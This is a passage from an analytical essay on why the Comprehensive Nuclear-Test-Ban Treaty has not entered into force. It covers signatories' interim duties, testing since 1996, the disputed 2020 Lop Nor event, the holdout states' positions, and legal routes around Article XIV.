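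- **States that have ratified** have it while they wait for entry into force, "provided that such entry into force is not unduly delayed".

In September 2016, the five nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The declaration made it hard for them to argue that a single test would not do so because the treaty could still take effect afterwards and ban all later tests.

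It is less clear whether the duty still binds the United States. The first Trump administration announced in February 2018 that it would not ask the Senate to approve ratification. In 2025 American diplomats told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the United States was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification". The Arms Control Association still maintains that every signatory is bound and that an American test would break the duty. Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues (2025) write more cautiously in *Tried and tested* that the nuclear-weapon states are "generally expected to refrain" from such acts.

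The argument that the United States is free of the duty rests on Article 18, which does not require formal notice. A government that has said publicly since 2018 that it will not seek ratification has arguably made its intention clear. But declining to ratify now is different from deciding never to join, and the word "currently" seems chosen to preserve that difference. When the United States wanted to end the same duty under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed, it wrote to the UN Secretary-General in 2002 that it did not intend to become a party. It has sent no such letter about the test ban, and it still belongs to the Preparatory Commission. The argument that it remains bound is therefore stronger, though it could end the duty with a single letter.

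The limit on ratifying states may prove more awkward. If thirty years is an undue delay, Britain and France could claim to be free to test because they ratified, while a state that only signed would still be bound. The drafters of Article 18 probably did not want that result, but Article XIV is strict enough to make it possible. Russia can no longer make this argument because it withdrew its ratification. The three holdouts that never signed have no interim duty.

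### Testing before and after 1996

Supporters of the treaty often argue that it works without legal force. Ajudeonu and colleagues call the near-absence of tests since 1998 a testament to its "normative strength", meaning that governments now regard testing as illegitimate and politically damaging. The totals below come from the Arms Control Association, which counts explosions set off together as one test, so India's five devices of May 1998 appear as two tests.

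| State | All tests | Last test | Tests since the treaty opened for signature | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 | 0 | Yes |
| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | October 1990 | 0 | Yes |
| France | 210 | January 1996 | 0 | Yes |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 | 0 | Yes |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | 0 | Yes |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 | 6 | No |
| India | 3 | May 1998 | 2 | No |
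| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | 2 | No |

States carried out 2,046 tests in the 51 years before the treaty opened for signature, or about 40 a year, and have carried out ten in the 30 years since. In January 2026 the current period without a known test became the longest since 1945, passing the one from May 1998 to October 2006.

The treaty explains only part of this change. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped testing before negotiations began, as the Cold War ended and, in the American case, after Congress imposed a moratorium. The treaty probably did more to end testing by France and China, which both finished a last series of tests during the negotiations and then signed.

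The last two columns show that every known test since 1996 was by a state that had not signed the treaty. Signatories have therefore kept their word, but the pattern does not show how many of them would have tested otherwise, because a government that expects to test has good reason not to sign. India gave such a reason in June 1996, when it refused to accept any restraint on its nuclear capability.

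The established nuclear powers have also had little need to test, because they have data from hundreds of explosions, as well as computer models and subcritical experiments. Brandon Williams, who runs the American nuclear weapons agency, told the Senate in 2025 that he "would not advise" testing. These countries' restraint is therefore weak evidence that the norm against testing has some force. India and Pakistan provide better evidence, because they have less data and no duty as signatories, yet have observed moratoriums since 1998. But fear of sanctions or of each other's response could also explain their restraint.

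North Korea is the obvious exception to the norm against testing, but its case also shows that a legally binding ban can fail. After its first test, the UN Security Council passed a binding resolution ordering it not to test again, and it has tested five times since.

### The accusations and threats of 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In an interview the next day, he said that Russia and China were testing secretly. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that both countries deny this. Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, suggested on 2 November that Trump meant tests without a nuclear explosion, but the White House did not confirm this. Russian officials said that Russia would be ready to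 test if the United States did.

The day after Trump's post, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the annual resolution supporting the treaty by 174 votes to 1, with four abstentions. The United States cast the vote against it.

The accusation against Russia dates from 2019, when General Robert Ashley, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was "probably" conducting tests with a small nuclear yield at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. When a reporter asked whether Russia was actually doing this, he answered that it had "the capability". Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, called the charge "a crude provocation". The United States gave no dates or data, so outsiders could not check the claim.

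The accusation against China is more specific. In February 2026 an American official told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nor, its old test site, on 22 June 2020. The official said China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. A second official, Christopher Yeaw, added that a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, part of the treaty's monitoring network, had recorded a "probable explosion" of magnitude 2.75.

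Floyd confirmed that the network had recorded something. As Mukhatzhanova and Alvira recount, it detected two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, but they were far too small for it to identify a cause with confidence. China denied the charge and accused the United States of "political manipulation", but did not explain the events. In October 2026 the Arms Control Association still considered the evidence from the Commission and other civilian networks inconclusive.

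Floyd put the network's threshold at an explosion equal to 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Rudaw, he told reporters in April 2026 that "we are way less confident" below that level. The monitoring data could thus show that something had happened near Lop Nor at the time the United States gave, but not whether it was a nuclear test, a conventional explosion or a small earthquake.

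How much this blind spot matters depends on what a state could learn from a test that small. The Arms Control Association argues that very small tests would be of little military use to the United States, Russia or China, and reproduces a 2002 table from the US National Academy of Sciences that supports this for explosions below 10 tonnes. But according to the same table, an experienced state could conceal some tests between 10 tonnes and one or two thousand tonnes and use them to partly develop the first stage of a hydrogen bomb. A muffled test of a few hundred tonnes could therefore be both useful and hard to identify.

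Governments could reduce the uncertainty before the treaty enters into force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let each other bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. Such detectors could show whether an experiment had started a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Arms Control Association and other groups had proposed measures at the test sites as early as 2005, but some governments called the idea premature at the time.

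According to the Arms Control Association, the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards an explosive test by September 2026, though the association believed the White House was still considering one. Even a simple demonstration test would take at least 18 months to prepare.

### Unpaid dues

The Commission had less money just as governments needed its data more. By the end of 2025 it had collected about 84% of that year's dues, down from about 94% a year earlier, and only 104 of its 187 members had paid in full. The members froze the 2026 budget at $139.3 million, with no allowance for inflation. In August 2026 the European Union expressed concern about the freeze and urged members to pay their arrears, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

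Much of the network is also wearing out. CTBTO warns that it has put off replacing major equipment for as long as it can, and that running equipment past its useful life is "not viable". Member states gave up $12.4 million of an earlier surplus to help, most of it for maintaining stations. They gave this money only once, but the cost of replacing equipment will recur for as long as the treaty is not in force.

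Entry into force might not solve this problem. It would make paying dues a treaty obligation, but United Nations members are also bound by treaty to pay theirs, and many pay late.

### Would entry into force have made a difference?

The event at Lop Nor in June 2020 is the strongest case that entry into force would make a difference. If the treaty had bound the United States and China then, the United States could have demanded that China explain the event within two days, and could have asked for an inspection. Inspectors could have looked for aftershocks, xenon and argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from a nuclear explosion strike calcium in the rock. Half of any argon-37 decays in about five weeks, so a team that arrived that summer might have found some, but none would be left to find by 2026.

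The treaty would also have made Trump's order harder to carry out, because the United States would first have had to withdraw under Article IX, with six months' notice. A test takes far longer than that to prepare, so the notice might not have delayed one, but it would have given Congress and America's allies a formal decision to oppose.

Sceptics can point out that the United States and Russia have abandoned several arms control treaties that were in force. An inspection at Lop Nor would also have needed 30 votes, a requirement China secured in 1996, so the United States and its allies could not have ordered one alone. Many other governments might have hesitated. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira thought it certain that the non-aligned members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not criticise China on the basis of American claims. The United States did not publicly describe the event until more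 than five years after it happened, by which time an inspection would have been nearly useless.

The answer also depends on which states would have been parties. Under Article XIV, the treaty could be in force only if China and the United States had both ratified it. Two governments willing to do that might not have been trading accusations in 2026. Under a looser clause, such as India's proposed 65 ratifications, the treaty could have been in force since 2001 without either of them. The United States could not then have requested an inspection, and China would not have had to accept one. Russia might still have been a party, since it ratified in 2000. If so, Britain or France could have requested an inspection on Novaya Zemlya in 2019, if they could specify where and when the suspected test took place.

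## Why the listed states have not ratified: how each holdout waits for another

None of the nine holdouts is close to ratifying. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in September 2026 that progress towards their ratifications had "ground to a halt". A year earlier, governments at the fourteenth Article XIV conference in New York thought new challenges had jeopardised the treaty's entry into force, according to *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs* (Bjertén, 2025).

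A named-state clause can encourage this kind of waiting. It gives a listed state leverage, because the others need its ratification. It also lets the state's government argue that ratifying would change nothing while other listed states have not ratified. And the state loses nothing by staying out, because no council or inspectorate can start work without it. But a government may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the clause, such as a hostile legislature or an armed neighbour.

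### India's offer of September 1998

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, less than two years after telling the General Assembly that it would never sign the treaty. The tests made a ban easier for India to accept, because its scientists now had data from more than one explosion. According to Mistry, India said immediately after the tests that it would consider adhering to "some of the undertakings" in the treaty. This was not an offer to join, since Article XV forbids reservations.

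Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee went further that September. Mistry quotes him telling the General Assembly that India was ready to complete its talks on joining, so that the treaty's entry into force would be "not delayed beyond September 1999", the month when the first Article XIV conference could fall due. He added that India expected the other listed states to join without conditions.

The offer committed India to less than it seemed. Vajpayee promised that India would not cause a delay, and India could keep that promise without signing as long as other states were late too. For the treaty to take effect by the end of September 1999, all 44 states would have had to ratify it by early April. 22 of them, including the United States, Russia and China, still had not ratified it in September, so nobody could say India alone was holding up the treaty.

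India missed Vajpayee's date before the US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, so the Senate's vote cannot be the reason. Indian politics is a better explanation. Vajpayee's coalition lost a confidence motion by one vote in April 1999, and India fought Pakistan around Kargil, in Kashmir, that summer. A caretaker government facing an election could hardly sign a treaty that India had so publicly rejected. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010) says that the Senate's rejection gave India and Pakistan a justification for not signing. The vote did give Vajpayee, who began a new term the same day, a good reason not to renew the offer.

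Ten years later Prime Minister Manmohan Singh suggested that if the United States ratified the treaty, India would probably start the process of ratifying it too, according to the Center. He would have faced opposition at home. In August 2009 K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped to prepare the 1998 tests, said that India's hydrogen bomb had fallen well short of its intended yield and that India should not sign. The government disputed this, but anyone who believed Santhanam had a military reason to want India to remain free to test.

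South Asian Voices, an online magazine about the region's security, reported in 2016 that some Indian scientists and security officials still wanted to keep that option. Others found the delays in Washington and Beijing "diplomatically convenient", because India did not have to take an official position while they lasted. The magazine also noted that India's complaints about nuclear-armed countries had been less convincing since it became one.

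India has lost little by staying out of the test ban. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, exempted India from its restrictions on trade with states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group cited India's pledge to continue its moratorium on testing but did not require India to sign the test ban.

India still observes a moratorium on nuclear testing but has not signed the treaty. It abstained when the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the annual test-ban resolution in 2025 (Deen, 2025, *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). It also voted against a paragraph of a Japanese resolution because of its views on the treaty. *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) repeats that India keeps a "unilateral and voluntary moratorium" on test explosions.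 Yet the same statement criticises moratoriums on producing material for bombs as "voluntary, reversible and not verifiable", a description that fits India's testing moratorium equally well.

In October 2026 Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, told the committee that India was prepared to turn its promise not to use nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal commitment. He also reaffirmed India's moratorium on nuclear testing, but IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment into multilateral legal* (2026) reports no similar offer to make the moratorium binding.

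### Pakistan's condition

Pakistan says it will not sign unless India does. The Acronym Institute described this as Pakistan's position in 1997, and ORF, an Indian think tank, did so again almost twenty years later. Pakistan tested about two weeks after India in May 1998. In August 2016 it offered India a bilateral agreement not to test, but India did not take it up.

Pakistan does not oppose the treaty in principle. Its delegate said that Pakistan supported the treaty's adoption in 1996 and had consistently voted for the annual resolution since then, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

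The strict clause reduces the risk of ratifying for Pakistan but does not remove it. The treaty cannot bind Pakistan before India ratifies, but signing would immediately oblige Pakistan not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and India would have no such duty. This gives Pakistan some reason to wait, though its rivalry with India is the underlying cause. A looser clause, which Pakistan opposed in 1996, would have given it a stronger reason to wait.

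### The Senate vote of 1999

The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". ORF calls the margin narrow and the Center calls it wide. Both are defensible, because the treaty came close to a simple majority but fell 19 votes short of the required two-thirds majority of 67. Only four Republicans voted for it.

Opponents made two main arguments:

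- Other countries could cheat by carrying out small or muffled tests that the monitoring network would miss.
- The United States could not be sure that its ageing weapons still worked, or modernise them, without testing.

Supporters answered that inspections would make cheating riskier and that a ban would preserve America's lead, since it had tested more than any other country. To address doubts about the weapons' reliability, President Clinton had promised to fund the weapons laboratories and to keep the ability to resume testing. The Acronym Institute put the cost of the planned programme of simulations and experiments at $4 billion. The programme was still new in 1999, so senators could reasonably doubt that it would work for decades, but they had less reason to vote so quickly. When Clinton saw that he would lose, he asked for a postponement. A letter supporting one was signed by 62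 senators, but a group of conservative Republicans insisted on a vote.

Neither of the opponents' main arguments depended on Article XIV. In 1997 the Acronym Institute had feared that senators would refuse to consider the treaty until India, Pakistan and North Korea signed, on the excuse that it was unlikely to take effect, but most opponents attacked the ban itself.

The requirement that the United States ratify the test ban removed a source of pressure on the Senate. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, that treaty was about to take effect without the United States. The test ban could not take effect until the Senate agreed, so senators who voted against it did not have to worry that other countries would elect its council and train its inspectors without the United States.

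No president has asked the Senate to vote again. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says he turned instead to New START, a treaty with Russia limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Republicans gained six Senate seats in 2010, which made approval of the test ban even less likely. Joe Biden supported the treaty but did not press for a vote.

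### China and Russia look to Washington

The claim that China is waiting for the United States to ratify is better treated as an inference than as official Chinese policy. ORF writes that China "maintains that it will ratify after the US does so", but the Center says only that China is "very likely" to ratify after the United States. China has long said publicly that it supports the treaty and is taking it through its domestic procedures, which does not commit it to following anyone.

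The inference is plausible, because China has tested far less than the United States and might not want to give up testing for good while its rival keeps the option. The Acronym Institute had already observed in 1997, before the Senate rejected the treaty, that "Beijing tends to wait until the US and Russia have acted".

Yet China could ratify first at little risk, since the treaty would not bind it until the United States ratified too. The Center said in 2010 that China and India had "no excuse" for waiting. But ratifying first would bring China little beyond goodwill, because as a signatory it already belongs to the Preparatory Commission and receives its data. China would have more to gain from ratifying if the treaty were in force without it, because it would have no vote on the council that decides on inspections. In 1996 it bargained hard over how many council votes an inspection should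 need.

Russia ratified the treaty in June 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. President Vladimir Putin raised the possibility on 5 October and signed the law on 2 November. According to Ajudeonu and colleagues, officials said that Russia needed to restore "strategic parity" with the United States, which had still not ratified.

This explains why Russia's step took the form of withdrawing its ratification, but not why it came in 2023. Russia had ratified only eight months after the US Senate rejected the treaty, so it knowingly accepted being bound by a ratification the United States had not matched, and it lived with that disparity for 23 years. By 2023 Russia was at war in Ukraine and had suspended its participation in New START. The breakdown in relations with Washington is a more convincing cause than the disparity.

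Because the treaty was not in force, Russia gave up little by withdrawing its ratification. It kept its signature, its place in the Preparatory Commission and its access to the data. In 1997 the Acronym Institute described a theory that Britain, Russia and China had wanted the strict clause as an "easy exit". Under this theory, they could sign the treaty and, if they wanted to test eight or ten years later, use its failure to take effect as an excuse. The institute acknowledged that this might seem far-fetched. Russia's withdrawal only partly fits the theory, since Russia blamed the United States rather than Article XIV and said it would not test unless the United States did.

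### Egypt, Israel and Iran

Egypt and Israel both link ratification to a comprehensive peace in the Middle East, according to the Center, but they disagree about what should come first. Egypt is waiting for Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept a regional zone free of nuclear weapons, which Egypt proposes at the United Nations every year. Israel told the disarmament committee in October 2025 that regional security arrangements must grow out of a shared political will among the states concerned, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not by itself solve the region's problems. Israel is waiting for other states in the region to join the test ban and comply with it, and has also asked for a finished verification system and equal standing in its regional group.

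Iran's official objection is to the nuclear-weapon states. Iran says the treaty "does not meet nuclear disarmament criteria as originally intended". In October 2025 it announced that it would vote for the annual test-ban resolution, but complained that the United States, Britain and France were still modernising their arsenals. ORF and the Center both infer that Iran's ratification depends more on Middle Eastern security, and Iran's objection in 1996 to having Israel in its regional group supports this.

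Article XIV gives Egypt and Iran an importance they would otherwise lack, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty already forbids them to have nuclear weapons. If Annex 2 did not list Egypt, Egypt's refusal to ratify would delay the treaty no more than Nepal's does. Because Egypt is listed, it can withhold a ratification that other governments want while it presses them about Israel.

### North Korea and the limits of leverage

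In 1997 the Acronym Institute reported that North Korea was expected to use its place on the list to seek concessions from the United States linked to a 1994 agreement on its nuclear programme. The institute thought the problem could be solved in time. Instead, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and began testing in 2006. Its weapons have given it far more bargaining power than withholding ratification could.

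North Korea's delegate told the disarmament committee in October 2025 that the country's status as a nuclear-weapon state was permanent, and rejected a paragraph of the test-ban resolution as a violation of its sovereignty. The Center suggested in 2010 that a peace treaty with the United States and South Korea might help bring North Korea into the test-ban treaty. North Korea has carried out four more nuclear tests since then.

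Leverage has brought the other holdouts little either. Egypt, for instance, still has not gained a nuclear-weapon-free zone. One reason is that other governments would gain little by rewarding one state for ratifying, because eight more ratifications would still be missing. A listed state would have the most leverage if it were the last one missing. While many others are missing too, it has less leverage but a stronger excuse for waiting, and for most of the treaty's history the excuse has probably mattered more.

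### Who waits for whom

| Holdout | What it is waiting for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | India's signature | Declared policy, according to ORF |
| India | Ratification by the United States, perhaps also China | Singh's remark in 2009 and analysts' inference; its statements in 2025 and 2026 set no such condition |
| China | American ratification | Mostly analysts' inference |
| Russia | American ratification | Inferred from its stated reason for withdrawing in 2023 |
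| United States | No other state; two-thirds of the Senate | The 1999 vote and the record since |
| Egypt | Israel's entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a regional zone | Declared policy |
| Israel | Changes in its neighbours' conduct, and equal standing in its regional group | Declared policy |
| Iran | Nuclear disarmament | Declared policy |
| Iran | A safer Middle East | Analysts' inference |
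| North Korea | Possibly a peace treaty | Analysts' inference; it calls its nuclear status permanent |

In the longest chain, Pakistan is waiting for India, and India is waiting for the United States, possibly indirectly through China. Supporters of the treaty therefore hope that American ratification would lead others to ratify. If China, Russia, India and Pakistan all followed the United States, the number of listed states that had ratified would rise from 35 to 40. The treaty would still not be in force, because Egypt, Iran, Israel and North Korea would not have ratified it.

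The link between India and the United States is the weakest, because it rests on a cautious remark by a prime minister who left office in 2014. When Australia introduced the test-ban resolution in October 2025, it asked the missing states to join "without delay or preconditions". But most of the reasons for waiting in the table are preconditions, and governments would have to deal with several of them separately, whatever Washington did.

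### Would they have stayed out under any clause?

A defender of Article XIV can argue that the nine would have refused anyway. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which did not name states that had to ratify it, offers a rough test. Six of the nine have joined it: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran. Egypt and North Korea have never signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified. This suggests that these three would also have stayed outside a test ban that did not require their ratification.

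The comparison is weaker evidence about the other six, because nuclear weapons matter much more than chemical weapons to their security plans or their rivals'. Their own conduct is better evidence. The US Senate objected to the ban itself, and Pakistan objects to India's freedom to test. Iran's complaint about disarmament would apply to the ban under any entry-into-force clause.

The clause naming the states that must ratify only partly explains India's refusal to sign. It made signing look like surrender in 1996, and Indian governments have since been able to put off a decision because the United States has not ratified. Without the clause, Vajpayee might have found it easier to sign after the 1998 tests. But the officials who want to keep the option of testing would have opposed the treaty anyway.

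A looser entry-into-force clause might have changed China's policy more than any other holdout's. China signed the treaty, stopped testing and cared about the inspection rules, so it might have joined if the treaty's council had been operating without a Chinese member. It might equally have decided that a treaty without the United States was not worth joining. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would at least have had to withdraw formally under Article IX.

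The defender is therefore probably right about most of the nine. But this is a poor defence of the clause, because Britain had argued that naming India and Pakistan would bring them in. If a state was going to refuse anyway, naming it only allowed its refusal to hold up the treaty for everyone else. ORF's article reaches the same conclusion from the Indian side, saying that supporters who want the treaty in force will have to amend Article XIV and accept that some countries are likely to stay outside.

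## Repairing a clause that has not been met: the legal options and their risks

States that want the test-ban treaty in force without the nine holdouts cannot amend Article XIV, because the amendment procedure applies only after the treaty enters into force. Lawyers and former diplomats have suggested several ways around this. Most would bind only the states that choose to take part, and of the 179 states that have ratified, only Britain and France have nuclear weapons.

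### The Article XIV conferences

The treaty's own remedy is a conference at which ratifying states decide by consensus how to "accelerate the ratification process". These states have usually met every two years since 1999.

The first conference, which opened on 6 October 1999, may have hastened some ratifications by giving states a date to work towards. Four listed states (Bulgaria, Switzerland, Mexico and Romania) ratified in the week before it. Ten more ratified between 2000 and 2012, but none has done so since, although the conferences have continued.

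CTBTO's *Report of the Conference* (2025) describes a recent one-day conference at which governments adopted their final declaration before finishing the general debate. The declaration contains fifteen measures, such as holding regional seminars and keeping a list of national contact points. The most demanding measure for the holdouts encourages them to report "on a voluntary basis" on their steps towards ratification. According to a footnote, Egypt and Israel joined the ratifying states in issuing the declaration, which urges nine states, including those two, to ratify "without further delay".

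Rauf (2025), in *Is a Critical Pillar of the Global Nuclear Arms Control Architecture About to Crumble?*, calls the conferences "performative talk shops" and complains that the measures have no timelines or enforcement. The conferences could perhaps do more, however. Carlson, a former head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, argues that accelerating a process means more than encouraging states to ratify.

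The ratifying states could, for example, penalise states that stay out. UNIDIR's history suggests that countries selling nuclear materials to India could make its signature of the treaty a condition of their contracts. It also suggests that governments might one day cut holdouts off from the monitoring network's civilian benefits, such as data for tsunami warnings. That would be harsh, and the one relevant case is evidence against it. Indonesia received a tsunami-warning arrangement in 2008, while still a holdout, and ratified in 2012.

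Such measures are unlikely because the ratifying states decide by consensus. *Beyond Article XIV* (Johnson 2003) describes how South Africa, Israel and Egypt argued until the last minute over how the 2003 declaration should refer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel and Egypt had no formal say in the decision because they had not ratified the test ban. But in practice signatories that have not ratified also help to write these texts, which makes it hard for the ratifying states to agree on anything that would hurt them.

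### Provisional application

Provisional application would let willing states apply the treaty among themselves before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the treaty provides for it, or if "the negotiating States have in some other manner so agreed". The test-ban treaty has no provision allowing or forbidding it, so the states would need a separate agreement.

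India helped negotiate the treaty, so it could argue that Article 25 requires its agreement too. That argument is probably wrong, because a 2021 guide by the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, refers to the states "concerned" rather than the negotiating states, and India would take on no obligations.

In the UNIDIR history, Rebecca Johnson drafts an agreement of this kind. Its main terms are:

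- Every article of the treaty applies except Article XIV.
- A state that has ratified takes part automatically unless it notifies the depositary that it does not consent.
- A state that has only signed may join by written notice.
- Signatories go on paying for the verification system whether or not they take part, unless they give notice of a change.
- The arrangement ends when the treaty enters into force. A state may leave earlier if it explains which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

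The states that have ratified would negotiate the agreement at a special conference, and the General Assembly could then endorse it by majority vote. Johnson thinks most of them would have to agree, but not all. Carlson thinks it would work only if none of them opposed it, because otherwise the treaty would split into two regimes with different members. Johnson's opt-out meets the legal part of this objection, since no state would be bound against its will, but it does not prevent the split. Britain and France could opt out if they were unwilling to accept a binding ban while the United States, Russia and China remained free of one. The arrangement would then bind no state that has nuclear weapons.

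Automatic participation would also cause trouble at home, because parliaments approved Article XIV along with the rest of the treaty. A government that let the treaty take effect early by saying nothing might have to explain why it had not asked parliament for approval again.

#### Could it authorise inspections?

Koplow (2017), in *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, notes that the states that set up the Preparatory Commission deliberately avoided the term "provisional application" and did not give the Commission the power to carry out inspections. A new agreement would therefore have to grant that power. Johnson's draft does this by applying the whole verification article. The participants could elect an Executive Council, whose 51 members could send inspectors to any participating state by a vote of 30.

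In 1996 the United States objected that provisional application could not oblige a suspected violator to admit inspectors. That is too broad as a general rule, because states that agree to apply a treaty provisionally are bound by what they have agreed. For example, the members of the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe applied it provisionally from July 1992 and began inspecting one another's bases that month, before it formally entered into force in November. But all of them had agreed to this, including those that had not yet ratified. Provisional application of the test ban would open China's test site at Lop Nor to inspectors only if China chose to join, and the Nevada test site only if the United States did.

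#### Who would pay?

The United States and China owe about two-fifths of the Commission's assessed dues. Under Johnson's draft, both would be expected to keep paying, but either could reduce its contribution by writing a letter. They might well do so if the other states set up a council without them. The draft also does not specify whether the Commission would continue alongside the new council or hand its work over to it. Carlson points out that any early start would need special arrangements for signatories that host monitoring stations or help fund them.

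#### Would it relieve pressure on the holdouts?

Some governments fear that the holdouts would feel less pressure to ratify once the treaty was working without them. Johnson argued in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* (2013) that the pressure would increase, because the other states would bypass Article XIV only until the holdouts ratified. She is probably right about a state that wants influence over inspections, as China did in 1996, because that state would see others running the council.

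Her draft weakens this effect by letting signatories join without ratifying, an option she intended for governments whose legislatures were holding up ratification. An American president could use it to bypass the Senate, which would then have even less reason to approve the treaty and good reason to be angry. A former American official told a Senate committee in 2016 that one reason senators had never accepted the Vienna Convention was that it might bind the country before they had voted.

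#### Only as a last resort

Johnson presented provisional application as a last resort. In 2009 she wanted governments to concentrate on persuading the holdouts, which also numbered nine then. She thought that if most of them ratified within a few years and only one or two still refused, the other states could consider applying the treaty provisionally, and she suggested 2012 as a possible date. An international commission on weapons of mass destruction had also said in 2006 that the time might come to consider this.

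That date is long past, but the other condition is no closer to being met. Nine states are holding out again, with Russia in place of Indonesia. Johnson designed her remedy for a treaty that one isolated government was holding up. It would do much less for a treaty that lacks ratification by three of the five nuclear-weapon states.

A smaller version would apply only Article I, the ban itself. Carlson finds this more realistic, because willing states could join one at a time without splitting the verification system. They could also bind themselves by public declarations. The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France had done this when it announced an end to its atmospheric tests. Most of the states likely to volunteer have already given up nuclear explosives under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the measure would add little unless Britain, France or a holdout joined. It would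 not provide for inspections.

### Waiving the condition

Carlson also considers whether the ratifying states could declare the treaty in force by themselves. In his view, each of them has a right not to be bound until all 44 listed states have ratified, and can waive that right. Waiving it would not amend the treaty or place any duty on states outside it. But once in force, the treaty would bind every state that had ratified, so all 179 would have to agree, and any one of them could block a proposal meant to get around nine holdouts.

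Carlson thinks an Article XIV conference might take such a decision. The 1996 record counts against this view, because supporters of these conferences had to promise that they would not be used to waive the ratification requirement. Carlson replies that governments are free to read the article differently today. They are if they all agree, since the parties to a treaty may settle its meaning together. If they disagreed, the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, would face some states saying the treaty was in force and others denying it.

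Koplow, an American law professor, proposes a second treaty, called an Implementing Agreement, to avoid the need for consensus. It would incorporate most of the test-ban treaty and let each state waive Article XIV for itself. Australia had suggested individual waivers during the negotiations, but Koplow's version would leave the 1996 text and its signatures untouched. States would have to consent to the new agreement, and he proposes a shortened procedure for doing so.

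Koplow's precedent is the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention. In 1994, before the convention entered into force, governments concluded an agreement that rewrote its rules on deep-seabed mining. This shows that states can change a treaty they have already ratified without waiting for it to take effect. But the convention had already met its condition of 60 ratifications, and governments changed it to attract rich countries that had stayed out. Koplow, by contrast, wants to change the test ban so that other states can proceed without the absent ones. The precedent supports his method but is little evidence of whether governments would want to use it.

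Koplow admits that his scheme is cumbersome and that ratification by the 44 would be better. The scheme has one clear advantage over a collective waiver, which is that a single objector could not stop it. But it would bind some ratifying states and not others, the outcome Carlson most wants to avoid.

### A new treaty with a different Article XIV

Governments could copy the treaty, replace Article XIV with a requirement for a set number of ratifications, such as 65, and open the new text for signature. They would not need any holdout's consent. The new treaty would provide for a council and inspections among its parties, but every state would have to sign and ratify again.

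Ramesh Thakur, who advised New Zealand on disarmament in the 1990s, warned in The Strategist that changing the requirement to 65 ratifications could weaken the ban, because many of the existing 178 parties "might not re-sign". He was writing about an amendment. His warning matters less for a waiver or for Koplow's agreement, which would keep the existing ratifications in place. It applies fully to a new treaty, because many of the 179 states ratified when doing so was easy and popular, and some would not find time to do it again.

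The signatures would be an even greater loss. The United States, China and Russia have an interim duty not to test because they signed the treaty in 1996. The United States voted against the annual test-ban resolution in 2025, so it would be very unlikely to sign a replacement. If the other states then treated the old treaty as abandoned, the United States could argue that its duty had ended. The drafters of a new treaty would therefore have to preserve the old one alongside it.

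They would also have trouble limiting the changes to one article. In 1996 India wanted a wider ban and Iran wanted Israel moved to another regional group, and both could make those demands again.

Thakur prefers to leave the treaty's text unchanged. He advises leaders to stop repeating that the treaty is not in force, because doing so may weaken a norm that most states obey anyway. This advice is sensible for speeches, but it does not help a government that wants an inspection.

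### Extending the partial test ban of 1963

All nine holdouts except China and North Korea belong to the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. That treaty is in force, so its parties could amend it to ban underground explosions as well.

A third of the parties can require the three depositary governments (the United States, Britain and Russia) to call a conference. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including those three. It takes effect for every party once a majority has ratified it, again including the three. India and Pakistan could therefore be bound by a change they had not ratified. They would have a weaker complaint than India had in 1996, since both accepted this rule when they joined, and either could still withdraw on three months' notice.

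Non-aligned states tried to amend the 1963 treaty to ban all tests before negotiations on the 1996 treaty began. An amendment conference met at their request in New York in January 1991, but the United States and Britain opposed the change and it was not adopted. Today such an amendment would need US Senate approval, as the 1996 treaty does. It would also not bind China, which makes it unattractive to India and the United States. The 1963 treaty has no inspectorate, so the amendment would have to create one or use the one planned for Vienna.

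### The Security Council

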